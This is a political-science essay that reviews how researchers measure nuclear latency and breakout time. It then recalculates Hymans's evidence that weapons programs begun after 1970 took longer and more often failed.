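Smith and Spaniel (2020), in *Introducing ν-CLEAR*, object that existing measures treat every indicator as equally informative and ignore measurement error. They use item response theory, a method familiar from school testing, in which some questions reveal more about a student's ability than others. Here the "questions" are nuclear activities, and each country takes the "test" every year. A standard version of the model is

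P(country i carries out activity j) = Φ(aj·θi − bj)

The unknown θi is the country's nuclear proficiency. bj reflects how hard the activity is, and aj reflects how well it separates proficient countries from the rest. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, as in Jo and Gartzke's equations. Unlike a simple score out of seven, Smith and Spaniel's estimates also include a measure of uncertainty.

The weights matter because some activities are stronger evidence of proficiency than others. Suppose 90 percent of proficient countries carry out a certain activity, compared with 10 percent of other countries. Observing it multiplies the odds that a country is proficient by nine. If the shares are 60 and 40 percent, observing it multiplies the odds by only 1.5. An index that counts activities adds one point in either case.

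The data file, *v_clear_df*, has 16 yes-or-no indicators for 8,086 country-years. Seven correspond to Jo and Gartzke's items. The rest cover two types of reactor, enrichment, reprocessing, submarines, and exploring, pursuing, testing and having weapons. Martinec's student presentation on the article, in *Almost Nuclear*, reports that exploration, reprocessing and power plants are relatively noisy indicators. A country that gets much of its total from those three should therefore rank lower than it would on a simple count. The result for reprocessing also casts some doubt on Fuhrmann and Tkach's yes-or-no measure, which counts a reprocessing laboratory as much as an enrichment plant.

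Martinec also notes that the method does not model how the activities depend on one another. A country that tests a weapon must already have fissile material, so the test and the plant are not separate pieces of evidence. Counting them separately probably makes the estimates look more precise than they are.

The estimates have two further problems for a study of speed. The indicators include having nuclear weapons, so using the estimates to explain who gets the bomb would be partly circular. Proficiency also has no unit of time, so the estimates cannot be converted into months. Sagan had already called the search for a single measure of latency "quixotic".

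### Do the plants save time?

A government that already has a suitable enrichment or reprocessing plant when it decides to build a bomb can probably finish sooner, because it skips the years needed to build the plant. Pilcaniyeu took eight years from the start of construction to operation, and Lucas Heights took seven. An article in War on the Rocks estimates that a country with such a plant would need "perhaps just a few months". Harney's team allowed 216 weeks for a first weapon even with a prototype enrichment plant. The two estimates assume different starting points, since a prototype may be far too small to supply a weapon.

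The historical record is hard to use as a test because weapons programs build many of the plants. Suppose every program takes ten years to build a bomb and opens its plant after seven. Because programs succeed only after their plants open, a hazard model would estimate that plants have an enormous effect on the yearly chance of success, even though the plant is a stage of the program and every program takes the same time.

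A better test would compare programs that started with a working plant with programs that had to build one, measuring how long each took from the decision to make a bomb. Only ten countries have succeeded, so each group would be tiny. Mattiacci and Jones found that latency makes acquisition more likely, but this does not settle the question, because the weapons programs may have created some of that latency.

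Most research on these plants is about their political effects, not how many years they save a country in building a bomb. For example, Fuhrmann and Tkach estimated that having one reduced a country's chance of being targeted in a military dispute by nearly 40 percent. In *Atomic Ambiguity*, Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark (2022) found that the United States made more cooperative overtures to countries that openly had laboratory-scale plants. In his 2024 book *Influence Without Arms*, Fuhrmann argues that latency helps deter enemies but can also provoke conflict.

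*Nuclear Weapons Latency* does estimate time, using a computer model of the routes to a deliverable weapon. In the model, South Korea would need less time if it developed either of two reprocessing methods or commercial enrichment, and enrichment would shorten the time most. The estimate depends on assumptions about the work and about what governments would choose to do. By the study's own account, modeling an adversary's choices added many more assumptions. The result is a reasoned forecast for one country, and it can't be checked against an actual case because South Korea has not built a bomb.

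### Miller: power reactors and outside pressure

Civilian power reactors are a step further from a bomb than enrichment or reprocessing plants, which fits Miller's finding that energy programs made no significant difference. Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries had power reactors in operation or under construction and never pursued weapons. The energy program came first in only five countries, and only Argentina had a working power reactor before it began pursuing a bomb.

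The yearly figures depend on what counts as an energy program:

| | Countries with a program that began pursuing weapons, per year | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor operating | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| Reactor operating or under construction | 0.51% | 0.20% |

The 0.17 percent figure is based on one country and the 0.51 percent figure on four. One of the four is Iran, and Miller considers its coding questionable because its reactor project was dormant when its weapons program began. Without Iran, the difference between the two figures is no longer close to statistical significance. After controls for income and industry, an energy program multiplies the odds of starting a weapons program by a statistically insignificant 1.4, compared with 7.24 for industrial capacity.

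The evidence that nuclear energy programs help countries finish a bomb is just as thin. Four of the nine weapons programs with an energy program succeeded, compared with three of the eight without one. Counting North Korea, which briefly had power reactors under construction, as having an energy program changes the figures to five of ten and two of seven. These figures also measure only whether programs succeeded, so an energy program could have cut a successful effort from 12 years to eight without changing them.

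Miller's data on foreign governments are more directly relevant to delay. In assessments of countries with energy programs, American intelligence underestimated weapons programs about 15 percent of the time and overestimated them 48 percent of the time. For countries without energy programs, the figures were 52 and 15 percent. So energy programs attracted suspicion but did not make the assessments much more accurate. Countries pursuing weapons alongside an energy program were under American nonproliferation sanctions in 29 percent of those years, compared with 8.9 percent for countries pursuing weapons without one. Miller suggests that sanctions can lengthen a program even when they fail to end it.

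An energy program can become an obstacle to building a bomb, as it did in Sweden. Swedish officials planned to generate electricity and obtain plutonium for weapons as a by-product. But their reactors used American heavy water, and by 1963 officials judged that reactors running on American enriched uranium made more financial sense. Using the American heavy water or uranium for a bomb would have put the energy program at risk.

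Enrichment and reprocessing plants attract even more attention from other governments. In the 1970s the United States stopped or restricted proposed sales of this technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. So even if a plant saves a country years of engineering, the country may not get a bomb sooner, because building the plant can prompt other governments to intervene.

### How to calculate breakout time

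A breakout estimate starts with the plants and uranium a country has now. In simplified form,

breakout time = time to prepare the plant + enrichment work remaining / enrichment work per year

*Nuclear Latency is Not Nuclear Proliferation* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, puts the material needed for one bomb at 25 kilograms of uranium-235, enriched to 90 percent. Some analysts think a bomb needs less, which would shorten the estimated time to build one.

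Suppose enriching enough uranium for a bomb takes 100 units of work and the plant does 100 units a year. Breakout then takes a year, not counting preparation. If the country already has partly enriched uranium that needs only ten more units of work, and it doubles the plant's capacity, the time falls to 10/200 of a year, or about 18 days. Limits on both stocks and centrifuges can therefore lengthen breakout time. The 2015 deal with Iran used such limits, which were meant to leave time for diplomacy, according to RSIS.

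The calculation assumes that the government has already decided to build a bomb. A government can take longer to make that decision than to finish the remaining engineering, or may never make it. Sagan argued in the 1990s that when China tested a bomb in 1964, India was perhaps six to 18 months from being able to test one, but India did not set off a nuclear explosion until 1974.

The measure also leaves out weaponization, the work of turning the material into a usable bomb. American intelligence analysts blurred the difference between having the material and having a bomb in the case of North Korea. Hymans writes that in the 1980s they asked whether the country would "develop and test" a weapon, but by the early 1990s they were inferring weapons from its plutonium. In 2002 the CIA told Congress that it had assessed since the early 1990s that North Korea had one or possibly two weapons. Counting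 from 1980, the program took about 12 years by the CIA's standard and 26 years by the date of the first test, in 2006.

Finally, a breakout estimate leaves out the chance that someone detects the work and interrupts it. If outsiders have a 10 percent chance each week of finding and stopping an effort, a two-week effort has an 81 percent chance of success (0.9² = 0.81), while a 52-week effort has about a 0.4 percent chance. Weapon designers working in an ordinary building may be harder to find than a large enrichment plant, so the weekly risk could be much lower for design work.

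### Iran: decades of work and a breakout time of weeks

Singh and Way date the start of Iran's pursuit of nuclear weapons to 1985, 40 years before the strikes of June 2025. Yet *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, reports that by October 2023 Iran could have produced enough weapon-grade uranium for a first bomb within weeks. By May 2025, American intelligence estimated that this would probably take less than a week.

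These figures are compatible because they measure different things. The 40 years include the war with Iraq, the construction of plants and a long period in which Iran chose not to build a bomb. According to the article, Iran halted its secret, dedicated weapons program in 2003 because of international pressure and the risk of attack. It then concentrated on enrichment as part of a hedging strategy, developing the ability to build a bomb without building one. If the weapons program ended in 2003, it ran for 18 years without producing a bomb, and the breakout estimate reflects what Iran built afterward under the hedging strategy.

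Iran's weaponization work lagged behind. Until mid-2024, American intelligence judged that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device. According to the article, Iran quietly advanced its weaponization work later that year while trying to reduce tensions. Building a bomb still required a political decision.

Israel and the United States attacked before Iran had a weapon. During the preceding conflict, Iranian officials had threatened for the first time to build nuclear weapons if their enemies crossed certain lines. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* concludes that the program invited attack instead of deterring it. This outcome fits the argument in NSI's *Influence Without Arms* (2025), a summary of a talk Fuhrmann gave shortly before the strikes, that countries with restrained programs tend to benefit from latency, while those actively seeking weapons risk preventive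 strikes. A shorter breakout time can thus reduce the chance of getting a bomb if it leads an enemy to attack.

Assessments from 2026 give less information about speed than those from before the strikes. In January, RSIS put Iran's breakout time at less than a year because it had already enriched uranium to 60 percent, but the commentary does not mention the strikes or estimate the damage to the plants. The June article in the *Texas National Security Review* mentions a broader campaign against Iran that began in 2026, but gives no new breakout time in its account of the threshold years. The American estimates for the material and the remaining steps both predate the strikes.

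Researchers cannot assume that those estimates still apply. To make a current one, they would have to establish how much enriched uranium Iran can still reach, how many centrifuges work, and whether it has other plants that inspectors do not know about. The time needed for weaponization would also depend on which specialists and equipment survived. The evidence is enough to describe Iran's capacity in mid-2025, but not to give a precise number of weeks for late 2026.

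### Plants that exist before the decision

Latency also distorts historical measures of the time needed to build a bomb. Suppose two countries each need 12 years of work. The first decides to build a bomb before starting any of that work. The second spends 10 years building enrichment plants to fuel its power stations, then decides to build a bomb and finishes 2 years later. If researchers count from the decision, the first program took 12 years and the second took 2, although both countries did the same amount of work.

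The two-year figure is right for predicting how quickly a country with working plants could build a bomb after deciding to, but not for judging how quickly a country could build one from nothing or whether engineers have become better at the work. India's two years from the 1972 authorization to the 1974 explosion are misleading in the same way.

Even the American program has a small overlap, since *v_clear_df* records enrichment from 1941 and pursuit of a weapon from 1942. The overlap can last much longer when a government deliberately leaves the decision open. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, a chapter of Fuhrmann's book, quotes a Yugoslav general's warning in 1977 that whether his country would have to start making a bomb depended "least of all on Yugoslavia". Yugoslavia had had reactors and a small reprocessing plant since at least 1966. If an attack had led Yugoslavia to decide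 to build a bomb, a dataset might have dated the program from the attack and left out the earlier work.

Iran could be an even more extreme case. If it decided to build a bomb in 2027 and had one in 2028, its time-to-bomb would be one year from the new decision but 43 years from the start of pursuit in 1985, and neither number alone would describe the effort.

If later programs more often started with plants already in place, counting from the decision to build a bomb would make them look faster than early ones. Researchers could reduce this problem by reporting both the years since the decision and the years since construction began on the first enrichment or reprocessing plant. The Nuclear Latency dataset provides many of the construction dates. The count from construction would include civilian work as preparation for a bomb, so it would be an upper limit for countries that built their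 plants for other reasons.

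## Hymans: the finding that later programs took longer

By Hymans's count, the nuclear weapons programs that succeeded after 1970 took more than twice as long as the earlier ones, and most of the later programs failed. Many specialists had expected the weapons to become easier to build, and Hymans quotes two predictions that he argues the record contradicts. In 1976 the economist Thomas Schelling predicted that within ten or fifteen years even fairly unindustrialized countries would have little difficulty producing nuclear weapons. In 2009 Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, two veterans of the American nuclear establishment, wrote that a well-industrialized country with enough money and determination could have a bomb less than three years after starting.

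### Seventeen programs

Hymans includes only dedicated efforts to build the bomb, and he counts each from the decision to launch it until the state succeeded or gave up. These are the figures in his chart, with the end year that each one implies:

| Start | Country | Years | Implied end | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | United States | 3 | 1945 | success |
| 1945 | Soviet Union | 4 | 1949 | success |
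| 1946 | Britain | 6 | 1952 | success |
| 1954 | France | 6 | 1960 | success |
| 1955 | China | 9 | 1964 | success |
| 1958 | Israel | 15 | 1973 | success |
| 1964 | India | 10 | 1974 | success |
| 1970 | Libya | 33 | 2003 | abandoned |
| 1970 | South Korea | 8 | 1978 | abandoned |
| 1972 | Pakistan | 18 | 1990 | success |
| 1974 | South Africa | 5 | 1979 | success |
| 1974 | Yugoslavia | 13 | 1987 | abandoned |
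| 1978 | Brazil | 12 | 1990 | abandoned |
| 1980 | North Korea | 29 | 2009 | success |
| 1982 | Iraq | 9 | 1991 | abandoned |
| 1985 | Iran | 26 | – | uncertain in 2011 |
| 2001 | Syria | 6 | 2007 | abandoned |

All seven programs that began before 1970 succeeded, compared with three of the ten that began later. The average times for the successful programs are

before 1970: (3 + 4 + 6 + 6 + 9 + 15 + 10) / 7 = 53 / 7 ≈ 7.6 years

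since 1970: (18 + 5 + 29) / 3 = 52 / 3 ≈ 17.3 years

Hymans puts the time at about seven years for the earlier programs and about 17 for the later ones. The fastest program in the table, the American one, took three years, which is the time Reed and Stillman thought sufficient.

Hymans used mostly Singh and Way's dates, but he removed Argentina, counted Yugoslavia as pursuing weapons from 1974, added Syria, and moved North Korea's success from 2006 to 2009. The last three changes make the later programs look worse, but they don't create the trend. With all four changes reversed, three of the nine later programs succeeded, taking (18 + 5 + 26) / 3 ≈ 16.3 years on average.

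Israel's 15 years are harder to explain, because they imply a later success date than either standard list gives, and Hymans doesn't include Israel among his changes. With the 1969 date in Singh and Way's March 2011 list, Israel took 11 years and the early average is exactly seven years. Using 15 years instead therefore makes the slowdown look slightly smaller.

### An average of three programs

The recalculations that follow are not Hymans's own. They use the years in his chart except where they name other dates.

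The later average of 17.3 years comes from only three programs, and their lengths vary widely. South Africa took five years, which was faster than five of the seven early programs. Pakistan took 18 years and North Korea took 29. North Korea accounts for more than half of the combined 52 years. Without it, the later average falls to 11.5 years, and the gap between the two periods shrinks from nearly ten years to about four. Leaving out South Africa instead raises the later average to 23.5 years.

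One way to judge such a small sample is to calculate how often a gap this large would arise if the starting period made no difference. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten successful programs as the "later" ones. In eight of them, the average time is at least 17.3 years, the average for the actual later programs, so a random choice would produce an average this high 6.7 percent of the time.

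All eight sets include North Korea's 29 years, because the three next-longest times add up to only 43 and the total has to reach 52. Without North Korea, there are nine cards and 36 possible pairs, and eight of the pairs, or 22 percent, average at least 11.5 years. The longer time among successful later programs is suggestive, but much of the evidence for it comes from one country.

The average of the successes could also understate the slowdown, because it leaves out slow programs that are still running. Hymans points out that if Iran had succeeded just after he wrote, the trend would have been stronger. Adding Iran's 26 years would have raised the later average to (52 + 26) / 4 = 19.5 years.

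### India can move the result either way

Hymans says that other lists of programs show the same basic trends. Jo and Gartzke's list is a useful check because its start dates differ from his for most countries. It has India starting in 1964, stopping in 1965 and restarting in 1972, so a researcher can count India's bomb as the success of an early program or a late one. The list ends before North Korea's first test in 2006, so the calculation below adds that test as a success.

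If India's program starts in 1972 and succeeds with the 1974 test, the times are

before 1970: United States 3, Soviet Union 6, Britain 11, France 6, China 8, Israel 11

45 / 6 = 7.5 years

since 1970: India 2, South Africa 8, Pakistan 15, North Korea 24

49 / 4 = 12.25 years

Dating India's success to 1988, when Jo and Gartzke say it had usable weapons, raises its time from two years to 16 and makes the average for later programs 63 / 4 = 15.75 years.

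The next table repeats the card test for these dates and for two other plausible treatments of India. The last column shows how many of the possible deals give the later programs an average at least as high as the actual one.

| Dates | Average before 1970 | Average since 1970 | Deals at least as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hymans | 7.6 | 17.3 | 8 of 120 (6.7%) |
| Hymans, but India 1964–88 | 9.6 | 17.3 | 15 of 120 (12.5%) |
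| Jo and Gartzke, India 1964–74 | 7.9 | 15.7 | 5 of 120 (4.2%) |
| Jo and Gartzke, India 1972–74 | 7.5 | 12.25 | 38 of 210 (18%) |
| Jo and Gartzke, India 1972–88 | 7.5 | 15.75 | 4 of 210 (1.9%) |

The later average is higher in every row, by about five to ten years, but the difference is significant at the 5 percent level in only two of the five rows. If India's program began in 1972, using 1988 as the date of its success makes the trend look stronger, because India is then a slow late program. If the program began in 1964, the same date makes the trend look weaker, because India is then a slow early program.

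None of these treatments is obviously wrong. The 1964–74 dates are probably the best guide to India's technical speed, and with them the averages from the two lists are quite close. But because the finding can change this much with the dates of one country, it can't support a precise estimate of how much longer later programs took.

### Counting the years of failure

Averages of successful programs leave out six abandoned efforts and Iran, which together make up most of the later record. A simple way to include them is to count every year in which a country was trying to build a bomb:

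before 1970: 7 successes in 53 program-years = 13.2 per 100

since 1970: 3 successes in 159 program-years = 1.9 per 100

The 159 years consist of 52 for the three successful programs, 81 for the abandoned ones and 26 for Iran. The early programs thus produced a bomb seven times as often per year of work as the later ones.

Chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large. The early programs account for 53 of the 212 program-years, or a quarter. If the yearly chance of success had been the same throughout, they should have produced about a quarter of the ten successes. The probability that they would produce seven or more is about 0.35 percent.

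This result also depends much less on individual countries than the gap in average times does. Removing North Korea, which cut that gap by more than half, leaves two later successes in 130 program-years, or 1.5 per 100. Treating India as a late program that ran from 1972 to 1974 gives six early successes in 43 years and four later ones in 161, but the early rate is still more than five times as high. Counting Iran up to the strikes of June 2025 adds 14 years without a bomb and lowers the later rate to 1.7 per 100.

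One objection is that Libya's 33 years and Iran's 26 make up more than a third of the later total. If those governments made little effort for much of that time, the later rate looks too low. Counting only the first ten years of each program limits the problem:

before 1970: 6 successes in 48 program-years = 12.5 per 100

since 1970: 1 success in 88 program-years = 1.1 per 100

South Africa's is the only later program that succeeded. Among the early programs, only Israel's needed more than ten years, so the difference between the periods is already clear in the first decade of work.

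### The early failures that Hymans leaves out

The choice of countries is a bigger problem for the success rate than the choice of dates. Hymans reports no failures among programs begun before 1970. He excludes wartime Germany, Sweden, Switzerland and Taiwan because scholars generally judge that they only "dipped their toes in the water". Jo and Gartzke list Germany, Sweden and Taiwan as having had programs, along with wartime Japan and an earlier Yugoslav effort. All five began before 1970 and failed.

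The table compares the two lists. In its version of Jo and Gartzke's list, India has a single program from 1964 to 1974, Yugoslavia's two efforts are counted separately, and Iran's program is extended to 2011 to match Hymans's chart.

| | Hymans | Jo and Gartzke |
|---|---|---|
| Successes among programs begun before 1970 | 7 of 7 | 7 of 12 |
| Successes among programs begun since 1970 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
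| Successes per 100 program-years, before 1970 | 13.2 | 6.8 |
| Successes per 100 program-years, since 1970 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Early rate divided by later rate | 7.0 | 3.4 |

The two lists give almost the same rate for the later period, even though they differ on Argentina, Libya, Romania and Syria and on how long Iraq kept trying. The rates differ mainly for the early period, where the five failed programs on Jo and Gartzke's list add 48 years without a bomb, 23 of them from Sweden.

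The early programs also did better on Jo and Gartzke's list, but the evidence is weaker than on Hymans's list. If the yearly chance of success had been constant, at least seven of the ten successes would come from the early programs about 6 percent of the time, compared with 0.35 percent on Hymans's list. Counting India's restart in 1972 as a separate late program further reduces the early programs' advantage, to about two and a half times.

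Hymans has a reasonable case for leaving these efforts out. He wants to measure how well states carry out a decision to build a bomb, and it is doubtful that all five made one. Jo and Gartzke date the German program from a patent and the Swedish one from the year a defense institute began gathering resources. Germany and Japan also lost a war within a few years of starting their programs, so we can learn little from their failures about how hard the engineering was.

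But the same standard has to apply to later failures. Hymans counts Brazil, although Jo and Gartzke's evidence for it is a 1978 project and secret work by branches of the armed forces, and they mention no order from a president. Researchers may also have downgraded some early efforts because they failed, as Hymans suspects happened with Yugoslavia.

The claim that every early program succeeded therefore depends on a strict definition of a program. But the success rate falls on both lists. Early programs produced a bomb roughly three to seven times as often as later ones, depending on the list.

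### Why abandonment is not neutral

Dividing successes by program-years treats an abandoned program as if observation had stopped. The Kaplan–Meier method, a standard way to estimate durations when some cases are unfinished, does the same. For each year with a success, it calculates the share of the programs still running that did not succeed that year. Multiplying these shares gives the estimated proportion of programs still without a bomb.

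For Hymans's later programs, the steps are

after 5 years (South Africa): 9/10 = 0.90

after 18 years (Pakistan): 0.90 × 3/4 ≈ 0.68

after 29 years (North Korea): 0.68 × 1/2 ≈ 0.34

The estimated share of later programs still without a bomb first falls below half in year 29, so the typical later program would need 29 years to build one. The same method gives six years for early programs. With Jo and Gartzke's list, the figures are ten years for early programs and 24 for later ones.

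These estimates are correct only if the abandoned programs had the same prospects as those that continued, and the histories of Libya and Yugoslavia suggest otherwise. Libya bought a complete kit for a centrifuge plant in 1997 and received a bomb design. When it gave up in 2003, inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing crates, according to *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*. Many of Yugoslavia's scientists and engineers had emigrated, including several key members of the original nuclear team. Neither country looked likely to succeed soon. If most programs ended because they were failing, the continuing programs were better than average and the true slowdown was larger than estimated.

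Other programs stopped for reasons that had little to do with technical failure. Jo and Gartzke report that South Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 after the United States promised to protect it. Brazil's president ended its weapons work in 1990, and Brazil signed a joint declaration with its rival Argentina. A capable country may have more to gain from giving up a program, because it can restart more easily later. Mattiacci and Jones, in work summarized by the Rising Powers Initiative, use this to explain why latency makes reversal more likely. If the most capable states gave up, the programs that continued were less capable than average, and the estimates exaggerate the slowdown.

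Iraq is difficult to classify. The International Atomic Energy Agency concluded in 1997 that, if the 1991 war had not interrupted the program, Iraq might have had a bomb made from its own material by 1994 at the earliest. Hymans thinks even that was too optimistic because the program was in poor shape. Even a 1994 bomb would have taken 12 years from Iraq's 1982 start, longer than six of the seven early programs took.

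An extreme assumption shows how much abandonment could matter. Suppose that every abandoned program would have produced a bomb in the very year it stopped, and that Iran would have done so in 2011. The average for all ten later programs would then be

(52 + 81 + 26) / 10 = 15.9 years

and half of them would have taken 12.5 years or more. This assumption is as favorable to the later programs as the dates allow, yet the average is still about twice the early one. Abandonment alone therefore can't account for the longer times, if Hymans's dates and list of countries are right.

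But it could account for much of the fall in the success rate. South Korea stopped after eight years by Hymans's dates. If every early program had been forced to stop after eight years, China, Israel and India would have failed, and the early record would be four successes out of seven. So a lower success rate does not by itself show that engineers worked more slowly. Governments may also have become more willing to quit, or their opponents may have become better at forcing them to.

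Mattiacci and Jones also found that the nonproliferation regime, the system of treaties and inspections, made states with programs less likely to abandon them. When failed programs last longer, they add program-years without producing a bomb. Some of the fall in successes per program-year could therefore be due to weak programs lasting longer rather than good ones becoming less likely to succeed.

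### What other researchers have tested

Hymans wrote in 2012 that very few scholars had paid attention to the trend. The main exception he named was a 2009 article by Lewis Dunn on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The statistical studies published around that time mostly examined related questions. Way and Weeks, who studied which governments seek the bomb, named Hymans and Montgomery as exceptions who had examined whether states can complete a project once they start it.

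*Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013) collects reviews of Hymans's book and his reply, in which he noted that all the reviewers accepted that later programs had become slower and more prone to fail. Their agreement adds little independent evidence, because they discuss his 17 cases and do not recalculate the trend with other dates. Their disagreements with him were mostly about the causes of the slowdown. Fuhrmann, for example, thought Hymans had dismissed rival explanations too quickly on the basis of a few cases.

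Hymans described the numbers in the book as "crude quantitative data". His reply also corrects the book's correlation between his index of government capacity and the efficiency of weapons projects, from 0.77 to −0.57. He says the relationship is still statistically significant, though he puts little weight on such a rough index. The correlation concerns his explanation for the slowdown, and it could hold whether or not later programs were slower.

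Hymans also cites Montgomery's 2013 chapter on nuclear assistance as statistical support for his view that poorly managed programs benefit less from foreign help. That view is about differences between countries, so it would help explain why later programs took longer only if researchers also showed that poorly managed programs had become more common.

Koch's *Explaining the Path and Pace of Nuclear Weapons Programs* (2014) came closer to studying speed. It identified government decisions to accelerate a program and modeled when states made them, using data on every known weapons program. Governments with weaker civilian control over the military were less likely to accelerate, while those with more independent nuclear agencies were more likely to. The models do not test whether programs begun after 1970 took longer. A decision to accelerate also does not guarantee a faster program, and Koch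 notes that its results can take months or years to appear.

Koch's approach does expose a weakness in every calculation based on calendar years, because a government's effort can change during a program. Pakistan decided to speed up its work in 1975 and again in 1977, then to slow down in 1989. It produced highly enriched uranium and tested a device without a nuclear explosion in 1983, and it could deliver a weapon by aircraft in 1986. By those milestones, it had a testable device after 11 years and a deliverable weapon after 14, compared with the 18 years in Hymans's chart. Even using 11 years lowers the later average only to 15, so the choice of Pakistan's end date affects the average much less than the choice of whether to include North Korea.

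## Why later programs took longer: the competing explanations

Building a bomb should have become easier over time. Many of the early scientific secrets became public, and Hymans finds that all but two of the states that started programs after 1970 had already run a research reactor for years. The two exceptions, Libya and North Korea, got a reactor soon after deciding to seek weapons. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain started without reactor experience, yet each built a bomb within six years.

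The choice of fissile material doesn't explain the slowdown either. The United States finished both routes at almost the same time, although some analysts think uranium enrichment is harder to master than plutonium production. Of the other nuclear powers, six first succeeded with plutonium and three (China, South Africa and Pakistan) with enriched uranium. Hymans considers South Africa's program the only truly efficient one begun since 1970. Researchers have therefore looked for the cause in politics: how leaders ran their programs, which states tried to build a bomb, what other governments did to stop them, and how much of a hurry the leaders were in.

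### Leaders who interfere with their scientists

Hymans blames management for the delays. He argues that getting centrifuges to spin for months is hard, but getting large numbers of people to work with both passion and care is harder. In his view, people do this well when they control their own work, because experts then make the technical decisions, and independence combined with national pride gives them a reason to succeed. He finds this pattern in the first four nuclear powers, including Stalin's Soviet Union, so it doesn't require democracy.

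Whether scientists get that independence depends on the state's institutions, according to *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*. Hymans uses two terms from the tradition of the sociologist Max Weber. In a "legal-rational" state, rules and customs discourage leaders from overruling experts. In a "neopatrimonial" state, one powerful man dominates, little prevents him from interfering, and officials expect him to. He tends to reward loyalty over competence, which harms the engineering. Most early programs belonged to legal-rational states and most later ones to neopatrimonial states, which in Hymans's view explains the slowdown. Hymans counts India as a developing country with fairly strong institutions, inherited from British rule.

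Hymans expects the leader of a weak state to interfere more in the program the more he wants the bomb, so greater urgency should slow the program down, whereas most other accounts imply the opposite.

Some of Hymans's evidence concerns reluctant scientists rather than meddling leaders. Many Yugoslav scientists trained in the West, where they learned that leading physicists found nuclear weapons loathsome and that they could have better careers abroad. Thousands of scientists and engineers emigrated, and two Yugoslav engineers ran the international safeguards department in succession. In an interview with *The Diplomat*, Hymans adds that Yugoslav scientists feared exposure of a weapons project would cut them off from colleagues abroad. Better management might not have overcome this reluctance.

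### China and Iraq: nine years each

By Hymans's dates, the Chinese and Iraqi programs both lasted nine years. China started in 1955 and tested a bomb in 1964, three years ahead of its original target. Iraq worked from 1982 to 1991, spent about a billion dollars and produced no highly enriched uranium. Both countries had domineering leaders, so Hymans has to explain why such leadership ruined only Iraq's program.

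In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans attributes China's success to General Nie Rongzhen, who led the project and put expertise above political loyalty, which was unusual in Mao's China. "As a manager, I am a servant," Nie liked to say. The project also finished before Mao launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966, during which the authorities sent leading scientists to work on pig farms. Hymans argues that if the project had stayed on its original schedule, China would probably still not have had a bomb ten years later.

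China's nuclear submarine project, which ran at the same time, did suffer this fate. The comparison supports Hymans's argument because both projects drew on the same economy, so national wealth cannot explain their different outcomes. But the submarine may also have been harder to build or a lower priority.

Iraq's scientists began with enthusiasm because they wanted to respond to Israel's 1981 bombing of the country's unfinished reactor. But Hymans told The Diplomat that they were never secure in their positions and split into factions that cared more about appearing to make progress than about making it. *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (Hibbs 2013), a review of Hymans's book, describes the project under Saddam Hussein's cousin Hussein Kamel, who took over in May 1987, when it had slowly begun to make headway. Kamel abruptly dropped electromagnetic enrichment in favor of centrifuges,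 bought equipment on the black market and intimidated the scientists with unrealistic deadlines. In August 1990, two weeks after Iraq invaded Kuwait, he ordered a crash program to produce a single bomb from reactor uranium that France and Russia had supplied, but it too made almost no progress.

Progress stalled just as the pressure increased, as Hymans's theory implies. But the period from May 1987 to the 1991 war is a short test of the theory. Switching to centrifuges would have taken any manager years, and the American-led bombing interrupted the work. Hymans replies that the war was not an outside accident, because Saddam chose to invade Kuwait without waiting for a bomb. He adds that the regime used its top nuclear workers as human shields during the war, and concludes that Saddam had already given up on them.

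Hibbs accepts that good management matters, but points out that Hymans is trying to prove "a far more ambitious thesis". The case studies can show that a manager helped or hurt a project, but they can less easily show that a state's institutions determine which kind of manager it gets. China is the main difficulty. In the essay, Hymans emphasizes Nie's talent, but in the interview he stresses that the Communist Party was a genuine institution that could sometimes restrain Mao. If the credit belongs to Nie, a weak state can succeed by luck. If it belongs to the party, researchers need a way to rate institutions before they know whether the country built a bomb, or they may rate the institutions as strong because the bomb worked.

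Hibbs also concludes from China's program that projects do best when they have high priority, a gifted manager and leaders who don't interfere. China had all of these, so we can't tell from this case which one mattered most. Hibbs says China succeeded after "about half a decade", which would put it among the fastest programs. Hymans puts the figure at nine years, which would make China slower than the other four nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes.

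Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's 2016 book *Unclear Physics* compares the Iraqi and Libyan failures. She too blames weak states, but she questions how much control the two dictators had over their programs. If they had little, giving the scientists more independence would not have solved the problem, because the leaders already could not tell good work from bad.

Hymans describes an Argentine project that illustrates the problem. In 1948 President Juan Perón chose Ronald Richter, an Austrian physicist with no peer-reviewed publications, to lead secret research on controlled fusion. Richter, who had plenty of independence, built a large laboratory on a secluded island and reported a breakthrough that turned out to be a mistake. The project also shows that mismanagement existed well before 1970, although Hymans doesn't count it among his 17 weapons programs.

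### Weaker states came later

Perhaps nothing about building a bomb became slower, and weaker countries simply made up more of the later attempts. Suppose industrial countries always need six years and other countries always need 18. If six of the seven early successes come from industrial countries, but only one of the three later ones does, the averages are

early: (6 × 6 + 18) / 7 ≈ 7.7 years

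later: (6 + 2 × 18) / 3 = 14 years

The average nearly doubles although neither kind of country has slowed down.

The kinds of states that tried to build a bomb did change over time. The industrial great powers went first, and several other capable states stopped short. In *Seeking the Bomb*, Narang (2022) describes Japan, West Germany, Sweden and Switzerland as hedgers. Shaw (2022), reviewing the book in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, notes that the United States accepted that Japan would seek its own weapons if it had no American security guarantee.

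Hymans largely agrees about which states tried. He told The Diplomat that those seeking the bomb in recent decades were among the least able to build one. He thought Japan or South Korea could build one if their leaders wanted to. He disagrees about which weakness slowed the later programs, blaming their institutions, whereas others might blame a lack of money or industry.

To show that a lack of money was not the problem, Hymans compares income per head at the start of each program, in constant 1990 dollars. The average was $3,773 for states that built the bomb and $5,520 for states that failed.

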